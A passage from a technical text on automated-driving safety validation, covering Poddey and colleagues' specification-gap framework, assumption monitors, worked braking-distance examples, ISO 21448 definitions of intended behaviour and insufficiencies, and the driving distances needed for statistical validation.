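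Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a mathematical example. Engineers have a few measurements, choose a straight line to describe them, and adjust its slope and height until it fits well. But the true relation is a sine wave, which no straight line can follow, so further adjustment is useless and the engineers have to return to the step where they chose a line.

The argument works only for omissions. If a description includes too much, a later step can often narrow it. For example, "obstacle" in a requirement for the emergency brake may at first cover drink cans, and a more detailed requirement can exclude them without contradicting the first.

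It is sometimes hard to tell at which level a case was lost. If the traffic code protects the woman at the crossing, the error is in the rule about the zone. Otherwise, the error is further up, in the belief that following the traffic code is enough to protect pedestrians, and the team has to go back to the product idea. An engineer may need a lawyer to find out which. The answer also affects the cost, because a team that abandons a level loses most of the evidence collected for the steps below it. Poddey and colleagues therefore advise a team that cannot convincingly justify a description to look first for an alternative at the same level and then go up one level at a time. This saves money when the error is at or near that level, but otherwise the team may spend a long time improving descriptions that cannot include the missing case.

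### A standard that nobody can consult

All of this compares a system with a set of valid solutions that only an all-knowing observer could define. Poddey and colleagues admit that developers have no direct access to this set. They also admit that the set's boundary is blurred and moves, because which losses are acceptable depends on the type of cause and on society.

The edge is particularly hard to find for automated cars. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues explain in *Risk Management Core* (2023) that engineers of driver assistance could use the human driver as a rough measure of acceptable risk, as long as the driver could overrule the system. At level 3 and above, engineers lack this measure and have no agreed level of reasonable risk to replace it. EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria themselves. People also disagree about which harms to count.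 Some would include property damage, while the safety standards concentrate on injuries.

*Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (Salem, Haber and colleagues, 2022) describes a car whose lane is blocked while the next lane, across a solid line, is free. Drivers should not normally cross a solid line, but the developers may decide that the car should cross this one and justify it as an emergency. Courts or ethics councils may then have to decide whether the justification was legitimate, but only after the car has crossed.

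The concept is also somewhat loose. In defining the specification gap, Poddey and colleagues treat what people implicitly aim for as the same thing as a valid solution, but the two can differ. A company might aim for a car that overtakes cyclists as closely as it can without touching them, and succeed, and the public might find the result unacceptable. It also matters whose aims count, since passengers and pedestrians want different things from the same car. Acceptable loss is the safer of the two definitions, because it at least allows for the people outside the car.

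A sceptic could add that blaming accidents on false assumptions is close to true by definition, because after any accident someone can name an assumption that turned out to be false. Poddey and colleagues offer definitions, algorithms and the outline of a development process, but no trial showing that teams who use them find more errors in advance. Their account is more useful as a guide to where to look for errors than as a finding about what causes accidents.

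Nobody can observe necessary behaviour, but one reason to keep the concept is that the fault is hard to state without it. Di Placido and colleagues use no separate term for necessary behaviour and compare expected behaviour with observed behaviour. They point out that a difference between the two can be good, bad or neutral for the system and its surroundings. Calling the difference bad requires a further standard, which in the drone example is the 200 mm the drone was supposed to keep from the wall.

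Poddey and colleagues answer the question more practically. They write the goal of development as a condition with two parts:

T̄ ≈ T† and T† ∈ {T̃ + loss}

The developers' model has to match the built system closely enough, the built system has to be among the valid solutions, and both conditions have to remain true under stress. Nobody can check this directly, so Poddey and colleagues replace it with a condition that can be checked. At every level of description, the team has to list its assumptions and the constraints the system must respect, plan what the system will do if one of them fails, and support all of this with evidence that meets agreed quality criteria. Measurements they call assumption monitors then show whether the assumptions still hold.

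The constraints come from asking what must never happen, such as hitting a person, before anyone chooses a technical solution. If all the assumptions are true, the car avoids unacceptable loss without them, but if some are false, the constraints act as a second barrier that may still prevent it. For example, if a car must always be able to stop before anything solid in its path, however the software classifies it, avoiding a collision doesn't depend on correct assumptions about where pedestrians stand.

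The barriers are less independent than they sound, because the car still has to detect that something solid is there. To account for this, the team notes any new assumptions whenever it derives a constraint or a fallback plan, then checks everything again until a round produces no new ones. Even then, the team may have missed some assumptions.

The quality criteria raise the original difficulty again, because someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Poddey and colleagues say that this depends on what society expects, which also makes the valid set hard to define. They add that no unified theory exists for combining different kinds of evidence, such as accident statistics and arguments about the design. Still, a regulator can read a list of assumptions and dispute an entry, which nobody can do with T̃. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated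 Driving* (2024), the source of the crossing rules, similarly argues for writing assumptions down, since data from the road can then refute them.

Developers can also use the valid set without knowing exactly where its boundary lies, by staying away from it. Poddey and colleagues advise against designing a system that operates mainly close to the boundary. A car that passes cyclists with the smallest gap people now tolerate will become invalid as soon as people want ten centimetres more, even if its software and the road stay the same.

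## What testing can and cannot reveal about the gap (2019)

Any test compares what a system does with what somebody expects it to do. If the expectation contains the same mistake as the design, the system passes. Poddey and colleagues use a diagram of overlapping sets to distinguish errors that ordinary tests can find, errors that only a monitor can find, and errors that nobody notices until they cause serious harm.

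### Eleven regions

The diagram has one circle for valid solutions, one for what the developers expect, and one for what the built system does. A ring around the second circle contains unexpected behaviour that an assumption monitor would detect.

The regions classify behaviour by whether it occurs, whether it is valid, and whether it is expected, unexpected but monitored, or unexpected and unmonitored. This gives twelve combinations. Invalid behaviour that never occurs and that nobody expects or monitors needs no number. Of the remaining eleven combinations, six cover things the system really does.

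| Region | Developers' expectation | Valid? | How developers can find out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Expected | Yes | Tests and analysis based on their own model |
| 2 | Expected | No | Tests and analysis based on their own model |
| 3 | Unexpected, monitored | Yes, by chance | A monitor |
| 4 | Unexpected, monitored | No | A monitor |
| 5 | Unexpected, unmonitored | No | Unacceptable loss |
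| 6 | Unexpected, unmonitored | Yes, by chance | Possibly never |

Region 1 is what developers want, and they try to make it as large as possible.

The well-built car with the old crossing rules belongs in region 2. It does what its developers' model predicts, so they can find the error by working with the model. The team that wrote the rules found it this way when its scenario ended in contact with the pedestrian. But the error came to light only when someone placed a pedestrian outside the zone and recognised the result as wrong.

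Regions 3 and 6 contain lucky cases, such as a car stopping for a pedestrian only because it mistook a litter bin for a second pedestrian. If a monitor compares the camera with the radar and detects the error, the case is in region 3, and the developers learn about the fault before it hurts anyone. Without the monitor, the case is in region 6 and appears to be a success.

In regions 4 and 5, the unexpected behaviour is invalid. In region 4 a monitor covers it and may pick up small incidents before a serious one. In region 5 no monitor covers it, and Poddey and colleagues say that only an unacceptable loss will reveal it. The developers will not be able to explain the loss with their models, so major rework follows. Uber's rewrite of its software after the Tempe crash was on that scale. But elsewhere they say that observation on real roads can reach region 5, so an alert test driver might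 notice a near miss before such a loss.

The other five regions contain things the system never does:

- Region 7 is valid behaviour that nobody planned for. It may be just a missed opportunity, but it can also include something that people silently count on.
- Region 8 is invalid behaviour in the developers' model that the real system never shows.
- Regions 9 and 11 are deviations, invalid and valid respectively, that a monitor is ready for but that never come.
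- Region 10 is valid behaviour that the developers expect but never get.

### A dark coat on a wet road

A car's stopping distance shows how one system can move between these regions. The numbers here are illustrative. A car travels at speed *v*, needs *t* seconds before its brakes act, and then slows at a constant rate *a*. Its stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the car travels 6.9 metres before the brakes act and 16.1 metres while braking, or about 23 metres in all. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it needs about 31 metres to stop.

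Suppose the developers assume that the road is dry and that the car detects pedestrians at 40 metres. In fact the road is wet, and the car detects a pedestrian in dark clothes only at 25 metres. She is 18.1 metres away when the brakes begin to act, and the car hits her at about 25 km/h.

| | Detected at 40 m | Detected at 25 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dry road | Stops with 17 m to spare | Stops with 2 m to spare |
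| Wet road | Stops with 9 m to spare | Hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h |

The expected behaviour is to stop with 17 metres to spare, but the effective behaviour in the worst case is a collision. The necessary behaviour would have been to slow to 44 km/h before the car detected anyone, since at that speed it could have stopped within 25 metres even on the wet road.

Without a monitor, the collision is in region 5. If the car monitors how slippery the road is, or how late it detects people, the case moves to region 4. The car also has to respond by slowing down to avoid the collision, and once the developers have designed and tested that response, the same case is in region 1. The two near cases in the table, where only one assumption fails, are in region 6 without a monitor and region 3 with one.

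The collision would be in region 2 if the developers had known about the wet road and the late detection but had never combined the two figures. Their own model would then predict the collision, and a simulation based on that model could reveal it.

Real braking varies with the road surface. Gautham et al. (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, note that on snow, a braking action that would otherwise prevent a collision may come too late. According to *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), the stop depends on the surface under each tyre during the emergency, not the average over a kilometre of road. The same paper warns that a car designed to always assume the worst may be annoyingly timid. If the car in the example always allowed for braking at only 2 m/s² and detection at 25 metres, it could never drive faster than about 33 km/h.

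### Passed tests that mislead

Suppose the developers test this car on a dry track with a brightly dressed dummy. The car stops after 23 metres, as they expected. They repeat the test a hundred times and conclude that the car stops for pedestrians at 50 km/h. The conclusion is false, but the tests seem to support it because the tests and the design are based on the same assumptions about the road and pedestrians' clothes.

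Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it much worse than missing evidence. A team with no braking tests knows it has to run some, but a hundred passes would give it little reason to look further.

More varied tests might not help either. The team could add a wet track with the bright dummy, then a dry track with a dark one, and the car would stop in time in both. Only the combination of wet road and dark clothes causes a collision. If the team records only "pass", all three series look the same. If it also measures the assumptions behind that outcome, in this case the braking rate and the distance at first detection, it can calculate that the car needs 31 metres to stop on the wet track but detects the dark dummy at only 25 metres, and so would hit it.

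The 2019 paper places the misleading argument in region 6, where valid behaviour keeps supporting a false belief. Such behaviour can also become invalid without anyone noticing. For example, the public might come to regard stopping only two metres from a pedestrian as unacceptable. The developers might follow that debate and still see no reason to act, because their model has the car stopping 17 metres away.

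A simulation can repeat the mistake if it uses the developers' model. Poddey and colleagues still value simulation for what-if questions and for studying a sensor's limits, but say that only real-world observation can reach regions 5 and 6. They want developers to combine this observation with simulation and analysis, and to use what they observe to update their understanding of the system. Monitors should also be independent of the model's weaknesses. For example, if only the camera records detection distances, the record will omit people the camera never detected.

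### Why a representative sample is hard to get

One remedy is to test in randomly chosen real conditions, so that wet roads and dark coats turn up as often as they do in life. Suppose one emergency stop in ten happens on a wet road and, independently, one pedestrian in twenty wears clothes that delay detection. One emergency stop in 200 then combines them, and a random sample of 100 stops has about a 61 per cent chance of missing the combination. A bigger sample would solve that problem.

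Testing still leaves a team to decide what to sample. A sample is representative if it accurately reflects the larger whole, but a team can check this only for features it knows are relevant. These depend on the system. Poddey and colleagues note that metal structures may matter to a radar, while heat may not matter unless the car has a heat sensor or heat disturbs its other equipment. A team therefore needs to understand the system's purpose, surroundings and technology well before it can say whether its sample is representative, yet it was testing because that understanding had gaps. The surroundings also keep changing. For these reasons, Poddey and colleagues reject proving safety simply by driving a set number of kilometres.

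Tests of chosen scenarios have the same weakness. Salem and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the validity of the behaviour they specify depends largely on how representative their catalogue of scenarios is. Someone would still have to show how far conclusions from the catalogue apply to the whole area where the car operates.

Engineers can reduce the amount of data they need by testing components separately. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero times, once and twice. Allowing for the small sample, the team estimates the chances of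 a miss as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are these chances, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The team would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate by testing the whole car, a hundred times as many encounters.

The formula assumes that the sensors fail independently. Suppose that heavy spray blinds the camera and the lidar together in one encounter out of 10,000. The chance of failure is then about ten times higher, yet a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such event. Werling and colleagues make the assumption only for a first analysis and include a separate analysis of dependence in their framework. Poddey and colleagues had already warned that showing even a certain degree of independence could be harder than the original problem. Component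 tests are still the better approach, because they replace a vague worry about rare events with a specific assumption that engineers can challenge.

### Two conditions

Condition 1 in the 2019 paper is the goal of development. It requires that the developers' model match the effective system well enough and that the effective system be valid, even under stress.

Developers cannot check this directly for the braking car, because they don't know how it behaves with every combination of road, clothing, light and traffic, including combinations that nobody has thought of. They also don't know exactly which outcomes society accepts.

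Condition 2 replaces this with something that people can inspect. At every level of description, the developers must have a complete set of eight elements, and the evidence for them must meet agreed criteria. The braking car might have these:

| Element | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Model of purpose, surroundings and technology | The car drives at 50 km/h in town and stops for pedestrians |
| Assumptions | Braking reaches 6 m/s²; the car detects pedestrians at 40 m |
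| Constraints | The car must always be able to stop within the distance it can see |
| Assumption monitors | A check for wet roads; a record of the distance at which the car first detects each pedestrian |
| Constraint monitors | A running comparison of stopping distance and visible distance |
| Recovery and degradation strategies | Wash a dirty camera and carry on; slow to 44 km/h in rain; stop safely if the camera fails |
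| Evidence-based arguments | Braking measurements on wet roads; detection trials with dark clothes |
| Quality criteria | How many trials are enough, and in which conditions |

Recovery means returning to normal operation, and degradation means doing less to avoid an unacceptable loss. The paper also calls for the system to improve after stress, an idea taken from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who calls it antifragility. In the example, a series of late detections on dry roads should lead the developers to change the car before somebody steps out in front of it in the rain.

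The paper says that condition 2 enforces condition 1 "indirectly", which overstates the effect. Condition 2 makes a false assumption less likely to remain hidden, but a team can satisfy every criterion and still build an invalid car.

### The algorithms in plain steps

Poddey and colleagues set out four connected algorithms for meeting condition 2. Together they amount to the following procedure:

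1. State the goal of the product and decide what will count as good evidence.
2. Describe its purpose, surroundings and technology in outline, and list the assumptions behind the description.
3. Decide which losses are unacceptable and derive constraints that keep the system away from them.
4. Derive monitors for the assumptions and constraints, then strategies for recovery and degradation.
5. Collect evidence until it meets the criteria.
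6. Check everything against each assumption that has come up since step 2. If this changes anything or produces new assumptions, repeat the check.
7. Make one part of the description more concrete while holding the rest fixed. Add the new assumptions, monitors, strategies and evidence, check everything for consistency again, and continue until the product is finished.

Steps 1 to 5 are algorithm 1, and step 6 is algorithm 2. Algorithm 3a chooses what to refine in step 7, and algorithm 3b refines it. If the team cannot find adequate evidence or a consistent description, the algorithms end in failure and the team has to try a different design.

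Step 6 can take a long time. Suppose the team adds a rule that the car slows to 44 km/h in rain. The rule assumes that a wet road allows braking at 4 m/s², which is false if the water freezes. The team then adds a thermometer and a lower speed for cold weather, which assumes that the road is about as warm as the air. This may be false on a bridge. The procedure ends only when a round produces no new assumptions, and the paper gives no proof that this will happen. In practice, a team would probably have to decide that some assumptions are too minor to list.

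These algorithms are meant for people to carry out, not computers. One instruction is to find the assumptions by a "conscientious process", which leaves the hardest part to the team's judgement. The amount of material is another obstacle, since a chain of ten descriptions would have eighty sets of entries to keep consistent. Poddey and colleagues acknowledge that managing so much fragmentary knowledge is "well beyond the state of the art". They report no experiment, so the paper gives no figures for how much work the procedure takes.

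*Formalisation and algorithmic approach to the automated driving validation problem*, by Stellet, Brade, Poddey, Jesenski and Branz, condenses the account to seven pages for the Paris conference and refers readers to the longer paper for the full formalisation. Its abstract states the purpose of the algorithms more clearly: their main goal is to identify violated assumptions. The longer paper gives more prominence to constraints. The difference matters to a developer because a list of assumptions protects against errors that someone has thought of, while a well-chosen constraint may also protect against some that nobody has thought of.

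### Assumption monitors on trial

Aniculaesei (2024), in *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems*, tested parts of this idea by deriving monitors from written assumptions and trying one on recordings from a carmaker's test vehicles. The function under test estimated a car's speed for the dashboard. A requirement from Euro NCAP, a European car-safety rating programme, allowed the displayed speed to be up to 5 km/h above the real speed but not below it. The design had to meet this requirement with a probability of at least 95 per cent, assuming that at least 75 per cent of GPS readings were valid and had an error of no more than 0.15 m/s.

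Before the drives, a model checker (a program that searches a system model for violations) had confirmed the design on those terms. The carmaker recorded one smooth drive and one with abrupt acceleration and braking, and the plotted data cover about 17 minutes of each. The GPS assumption held on both drives. On the smooth drive, the displayed speed was about 0.5 to 3 km/h too high, as the requirement allowed, but on the other it fell 1 km/h below the real speed after about 50 seconds. Aniculaesei's explanation is that the car had stopped and its wheel sensors provided no valid speed measurements.

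An error of 1 km/h is hardly dangerous, but the result shows a limit of the method. The thesis explains the method with three service-robot cases: the assumption and the requirement both hold, only the assumption fails, or both fail. The test drive produced a fourth case, in which the requirement failed while the monitored assumption held. The GPS monitor could not warn of a problem with the wheel sensors. It also used a running frequency, so after 750 seconds of good readings the GPS could be wrong for the next 250 seconds without violating the 75 per cent assumption.

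*Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) reports a more encouraging result from a simulated service robot. With monitoring added to formal verification, the robot met its safety requirement in a wider range of surroundings than its original assumptions covered.

Identifying which assumption has failed helps a robot or car recover. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a compiler that turns written assumptions about a robot's surroundings into a monitor. At each step, the monitor returns the set of violated assumptions, which the robot can use to recover. The braking car could use such a result to distinguish a wet road, which calls for lower speed, from a dirty camera, which it may be able to wash.

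An alarm is less useful if the system is usually safe when the alarm sounds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) shows that the chance of the system being safe despite violated assumptions is at most e₁ + e₂, provided that the failure of the model, and of the assumptions, coincides closely enough with a loss of safety, with margins e₁ and e₂. If these margins were 0.05 and 0.10, the system would be safe in at most 15 per cent of such cases. In the 2019 diagram, the theorem limits region 3 relative to region 4. It does not help with region 5, where the team has not written the assumption down. The paper also reports that one monitor for a complete set of assumptions is difficult to build, so it divides the assumptions into smaller ones that available monitors can handle.

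The result may be uncertain even when the monitor covers the right assumption. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that monitors typically report only whether a constraint is violated, without a measure of confidence in the probability of failure. The car may also be unable to determine what conditions it is in. For instance, it is unclear whether a rule for wet roads applies to a road that is damp after a shower.

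The timing of a check also matters. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021) analysed a video of a human driver who began to overtake when the road looked clear, but a dip and a bend had hidden an oncoming vehicle. Checking the stopping distance only at the start cannot establish whether the manoeuvre will stay safe, so the paper recommends repeating such checks continually.

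*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks developers to specify the signal, threshold, response and deadline for every monitored assumption, and who is responsible for resolving the event. The braking car needs about 1.7 seconds and 22 metres to slow gently from 50 to 44 km/h, at 1 m/s². It has to finish slowing by the time it is 25 metres from the pedestrian, so its deadline for starting is about 47 metres away, before the camera can detect her. A monitor that measures grip only during the emergency stop would be too late. The car needs an earlier sign, such as rain on the windscreen, and using that sign requires another assumption about how rain affects the road.

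Some monitors check for unfamiliar situations instead of following a written list. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines a monitor that checks for disagreement between perception models with one that checks for objects or behaviour unlike the training data. This could help with cases that developers failed to anticipate, although it could still miss a familiar-looking scene in which all the models make the same mistake. In an initial qualitative evaluation, which tested each monitor separately, the monitors detected such inconsistencies and unfamiliar scenes. Quantitative tests on public roads were still to come. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) had evaluated an earlier version in a laboratory and on a test track.

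*EvoEye* (2026) describes a larger comparison using Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. It compares a monitor that adapts itself with a learned alternative and two rule-based indicators, one of which is the time left before a collision. It uses 12 hours of driving data for each of two situations, cars cutting in on a motorway and intersections without protected turns. The comparison measures how well the monitors detect impending safety violations, not whether they identify the false assumption behind them. Developers need both kinds of information, because a warning may save one pedestrian but leaves the faulty design in every other car.

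## How ISO 21448 defines intended behaviour and its insufficiencies (2019 to 2022)

ISO published its first document on SOTIF, ISO/PAS 21448, in January 2019 as a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of standard. ISO meant it mainly for emergency braking and for driver assistance at automation levels 1 and 2. The full standard, ISO 21448, replaced it in June 2022 and covers levels 1 to 5. The new edition rewords the definition of intended behaviour, and adds and defines a term for flaws in the specification itself.

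### Two definitions of intended behaviour

In 2019, ISO defined intended behaviour as "specified behaviour of the intended functionality including interaction with items". Items are systems in the sense of ISO 26262, so the intended behaviour of an emergency brake included how it works with the car's other systems. ISO defined intended functionality as "behaviour specified for a system". The two definitions are almost circular, but in both "intended" means specified.

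In 2022, ISO shortened the definition of intended behaviour to "behaviour of the intended functionality" and defined intended functionality as "specified functionality" at the level of the whole vehicle. The definition of intended behaviour no longer mentions items, but this changes little, since a description of the whole vehicle has to cover how its systems work together.

Moving the word "specified" from the behaviour to the functionality could matter more. In 2019, ISO described a line of cars that all use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Each car responds slightly late, and the delays build up along the line until a car cannot brake hard enough and its driver has to step in. Nobody specified this braking pattern, so it was hardly intended behaviour under the 2019 definition. It could be under the 2022 definition, because it is how the specified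 function behaves when several cars use it together. But the move may only be a change of wording, since a note to the new definition still refers to the intended behaviour "specified by the developer".

According to a note in both editions, intended behaviour is what the developer regards as nominal, given the limits of the components and technology. If a camera can recognise pedestrians only up to 40 metres away, the car still shows its intended behaviour when it doesn't respond to someone 60 metres away. But if that limit contributes to hazardous behaviour, ISO classes it as a performance insufficiency, whether or not the developers knew about it.

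An example from 2019 shows how confusing this can get. Developers know that an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system will sometimes mistake something harmless for a car, so they limit how hard it may brake. ISO treats this limit as part of the intended behaviour, and its sample safety goal concerns "unintended AEB braking within design intent". Here, "unintended" means that nobody wanted the car to brake at that moment, while "design intent" refers to the limits in the specification. The goal is to prevent such braking from lasting longer than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no need for it. Because the specification permits the braking, developers have to rely on a driver's judgement to decide whether it was unwanted.

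The 2022 edition added a second note, about the driver. A lane-keeping system that hands back control when the lane markings disappear may be acceptably safe and still surprise a driver who expected it to keep steering.

### Can intended behaviour be unsafe?

In that second note, ISO writes that the intended behaviour, "while not representing unreasonable risk", might not match what the driver expects. Taken literally, this makes intended behaviour safe by definition. That is hard to reconcile with ISO's definition of an insufficiency of specification as a specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour under certain conditions. If the specification can be hazardous, so can the behaviour it specifies, as with the car that follows the old crossing rules past a pedestrian.

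One of several ways to reconcile the two passages is to read "while" as "even when". The note then covers only acceptably safe behaviour, which may still surprise the driver. This reading fits the text best, because the note is about drivers and because ISO acknowledges in the introduction that the intended functionality can cause hazardous behaviour in a fault-free system.

The absence of unreasonable risk could also be something developers have to achieve by the time they release the car. The specification may be insufficient early in development, and SOTIF work then corrects it. This matches ISO's process, but it cannot be the whole answer. ISO also notes that an insufficiency may be unknown at any point in a system's life, so a car on sale may have one that its developers have not found.

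Or the two passages may concern different things, since hazardous behaviour can be so rare or so mild that the risk remains reasonable. In a 2019 example from ISO, developers improve a radar brake until the only known false target it still reacts to is a moving drink can. They assume that a can will very rarely move in front of the car, so they judge the risk to be reasonable and leave this insufficiency in place.

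On any of these readings, a manufacturer's report that a car "behaved as intended" does not show that it behaved safely. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out a gap in the definition, since "society's demands, the engineers' intention and its resulting specification can all differ". This is close to Poddey and colleagues' distinction between necessary and expected behaviour, but adds the specification as a third element.

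### From an incomplete specification to harm

The 2022 edition describes how an insufficiency leads to harm. A specific condition of the driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates the insufficiency. If the insufficiency is in one element, such as the camera, that element produces a faulty output. This output may make the whole vehicle behave hazardously, either alone or only in combination with others. The hazardous behaviour creates a hazard. Harm follows only if the scenario also contains conditions in which the hazard can cause it, and if nobody gains control in time.

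ISO gives two brief examples of insufficient specifications. In one, an incomplete specification of the following distance for adaptive cruise control causes a car to drive too close to the vehicle in front. In the other, the specification omits an uncommon road sign, so the system cannot process it. The details in the table below are invented.

| Step | Following distance | Uncommon road sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
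| Insufficiency of specification | The minimum gap is 30 m at every speed | The list of signs omits a speed limit sign used at roadworks |
| Triggering condition | The car is following another at 130 km/h | The car passes this sign |
| Hazardous behaviour | It stays 30 m behind, a gap of 0.8 seconds | It drives at 120 km/h where the limit is 60 km/h |
| Hazard | A possible rear-end collision | A possible collision at the roadworks |
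| Condition in which harm can follow | The car in front brakes hard | Traffic has stopped around a bend |
| Lack of control | The driver reacts too late | The driver reacts too late |
| Harm | People in either car are injured | People in the stopped traffic are injured |

At 50 km/h, a gap of 30 metres lasts 2.2 seconds, so tests in town would probably not reveal the insufficiency.

Performance insufficiencies follow the same sequence. In another ISO example, an emergency braking system brakes on a motorway because its inaccurate perception misclassifies a road sign as a vehicle. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) shows that the two kinds of insufficiency can look similar from outside. The specification is insufficient if it sets a detection range too short for the ODD, while performance is insufficient if the detector misses too many obstacles within its range. Either can cause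 a car to fail to brake for the same obstacle, but developers correct the first by changing the requirement and the second by improving the detector.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima also find the model too coarse for systems that make many small errors. A detector that misses an obstacle in a single camera frame may do no harm, because the car can brake harder afterwards. If the detector keeps missing the obstacle as the car approaches, the car may hit it. They therefore describe errors as patterns over time, for example by the total time the car fails to detect an obstacle.

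At level 2, the driver is part of the sequence of events that can lead to harm. ISO describes a car that takes a wrong path on a motorway because of an insufficiency in its sensing. The driver is inattentive, and the camera that should detect the inattention also has an insufficiency. Harm can occur only if the driver is inattentive while the triggering conditions for both insufficiencies are present. ISO calls the inattention indirect misuse because it does not cause the wrong path but makes it harder to correct. Direct misuse, such as switching on a motorway function in town, can itself trigger hazardous behaviour. The inattention of Uber's operator in Tempe would be indirect misuse, although the standard covers only series-production vehicles.

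Putze and colleagues find that the definitions behind this model rely on a central term, "hazardous behaviour", that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines. ISO uses the term to define hazards, triggering conditions and both kinds of insufficiency. The obvious definition, behaviour that results from an insufficiency and can lead to a hazard, would therefore be circular. They conclude that SOTIF itself is not clearly defined. They propose defining a hazard simply as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

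Other terms have similar problems. "Scenario" depends on "situation", which is not defined. ISO 21448 takes its definition of "exposure" from ISO 26262, and that definition refers to a failure mode, although SOTIF is about systems that have not failed. An engineer can trace the cause of a collision without resolving these problems, but they matter more when a team has to assign a probability to each step, because two teams may count different things.

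### Four areas and the way back to the specification

Both editions divide driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know them and whether they are hazardous. The 2019 edition uses "safe" and "unsafe" for the second distinction.

| | Known | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

Developers try to enlarge area 1 and shrink areas 2 and 3. The scenario with the pedestrian outside the crossing zone starts in area 3. It moves to area 2 when someone discovers that the car would not stop for her, and to area 1 if the team then repairs the rules. This division is coarser than the eleven regions of Poddey and colleagues, which also distinguish a correct stop from a lucky one.

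In the process ISO set out in 2019, developers begin with a specification and ask what harm the function could do. If harm is possible, they look for the events that could trigger it and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they improve the system, restrict the function or hand control to the driver, then update the specification and repeat the analysis. Verification deals mainly with area 2 and validation with area 3. If the results of either are unacceptable, developers go back and modify the function. The 2022 edition added monitoring after the car is on sale, which can restart the process.

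ISO gives the example of a lane-keeping system that steers when the car gets too close to the edge of its lane. The specification doesn't cover drivers who let go of the wheel. The analysis shows that a driver might rely on the system and drive hands-off, and that crossing lane markings near a construction zone could then cause a dangerous steering movement that the driver cannot correct in time. The team adds a sensor that detects whether the driver is holding the wheel, and a warning for when the driver is not. Both become part of the specification, which changes the system's intended behaviour.

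Restricting the function can also move a scenario out of area 2. For example, if a snowstorm blinds all the sensors, the car may prompt the driver to take over. This option costs less than a better sensor but makes the product less useful, and a level 4 vehicle may have no driver to take over.

Area 3 is harder because nobody can list what is in it. In 2019, ISO asked developers to minimise it "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort" and to argue that what remains is small enough. Part of that argument may be statistical.

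### Why a small rate takes 30 million kilometres

Developers first set an acceptance criterion, which represents the absence of unreasonable risk. It can be a maximum accident rate, perhaps based on traffic statistics. ISO suggests choosing it on the principle that a new system should be at least as good overall as comparable existing ones, or that its risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Developers then set validation targets, values they use to argue that the system meets the criterion. One target might be to drive a certain distance without hazardous behaviour.

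Suppose the criterion is a rate below one event per 10 million kilometres. If events happen independently and at a constant rate λ, the chance of none over a distance τ is e^(−λτ). To show with confidence α that the rate is below λ, developers need a distance over which a car with exactly that rate would have only a chance of 1 − α of avoiding an event:

τ = −ln(1 − α)/λ

For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so the car has to drive about 30 million kilometres without an event. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 50 km/h would cover that distance in about eight months. After 10 million kilometres without an event, the confidence would be 63 per cent.

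The formula is in the 2019 edition, where ISO writes that such a drive shows a rate "greater than or equal to" λ, evidently a mistake for "less than". ISO also warns that if an event happens early in testing, continuing may require more driving than starting again from zero. With the same assumptions, a test plan that allows for one event needs about 47 million kilometres in total, so an event after 5 million would leave about 42 million to drive.

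Developers can reduce the distance by counting hazardous behaviour instead of harm, because it happens more often. Putze and colleagues analyse an example of this from an annex to the 2022 edition, which relates the acceptable rate of harm, A, to the rate of hazardous behaviour, R:

A = R × P(E|B) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

The three probabilities are that the behaviour happens in a scenario where it can cause harm, that nobody controls the situation, and that the harm is of the relevant severity. For instance, the acceptable rate of injuries from a car braking needlessly might be one per 10 million kilometres. If another car is close behind in one case in ten, its driver fails to avoid a collision in one in ten of those cases, and one collision in ten injures someone, then needless braking is acceptable once per 10,000 kilometres. Demonstrating this rate with 95 per cent confidence takes 30,000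 kilometres of driving, a thousandth of the distance needed to demonstrate the injury rate directly.

Putze and colleagues find that the probabilities in the calculation leave out relevant conditions. The severity of a collision, for example, may depend on the original behaviour as well as on whether anyone controlled the situation. The calculation also considers only one hazardous behaviour, though several may lead to the same harm. In their example, plates of ice falling from a lorry can hit a car that is too close because it could not detect the ice, or one that makes a badly specified evasive manoeuvre. If each behaviour were allowed the whole acceptable rate, the total could be twice what is acceptable.

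The example's third fault is that it treats the probabilities from field data as independent of the system. If the car that brakes needlessly operates only in traffic jams, another car will almost always be close behind, and the required distance rises tenfold to 300,000 kilometres, other things being equal.

Putze and colleagues propose adding up all the known routes to a harm H. Each combines a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E:

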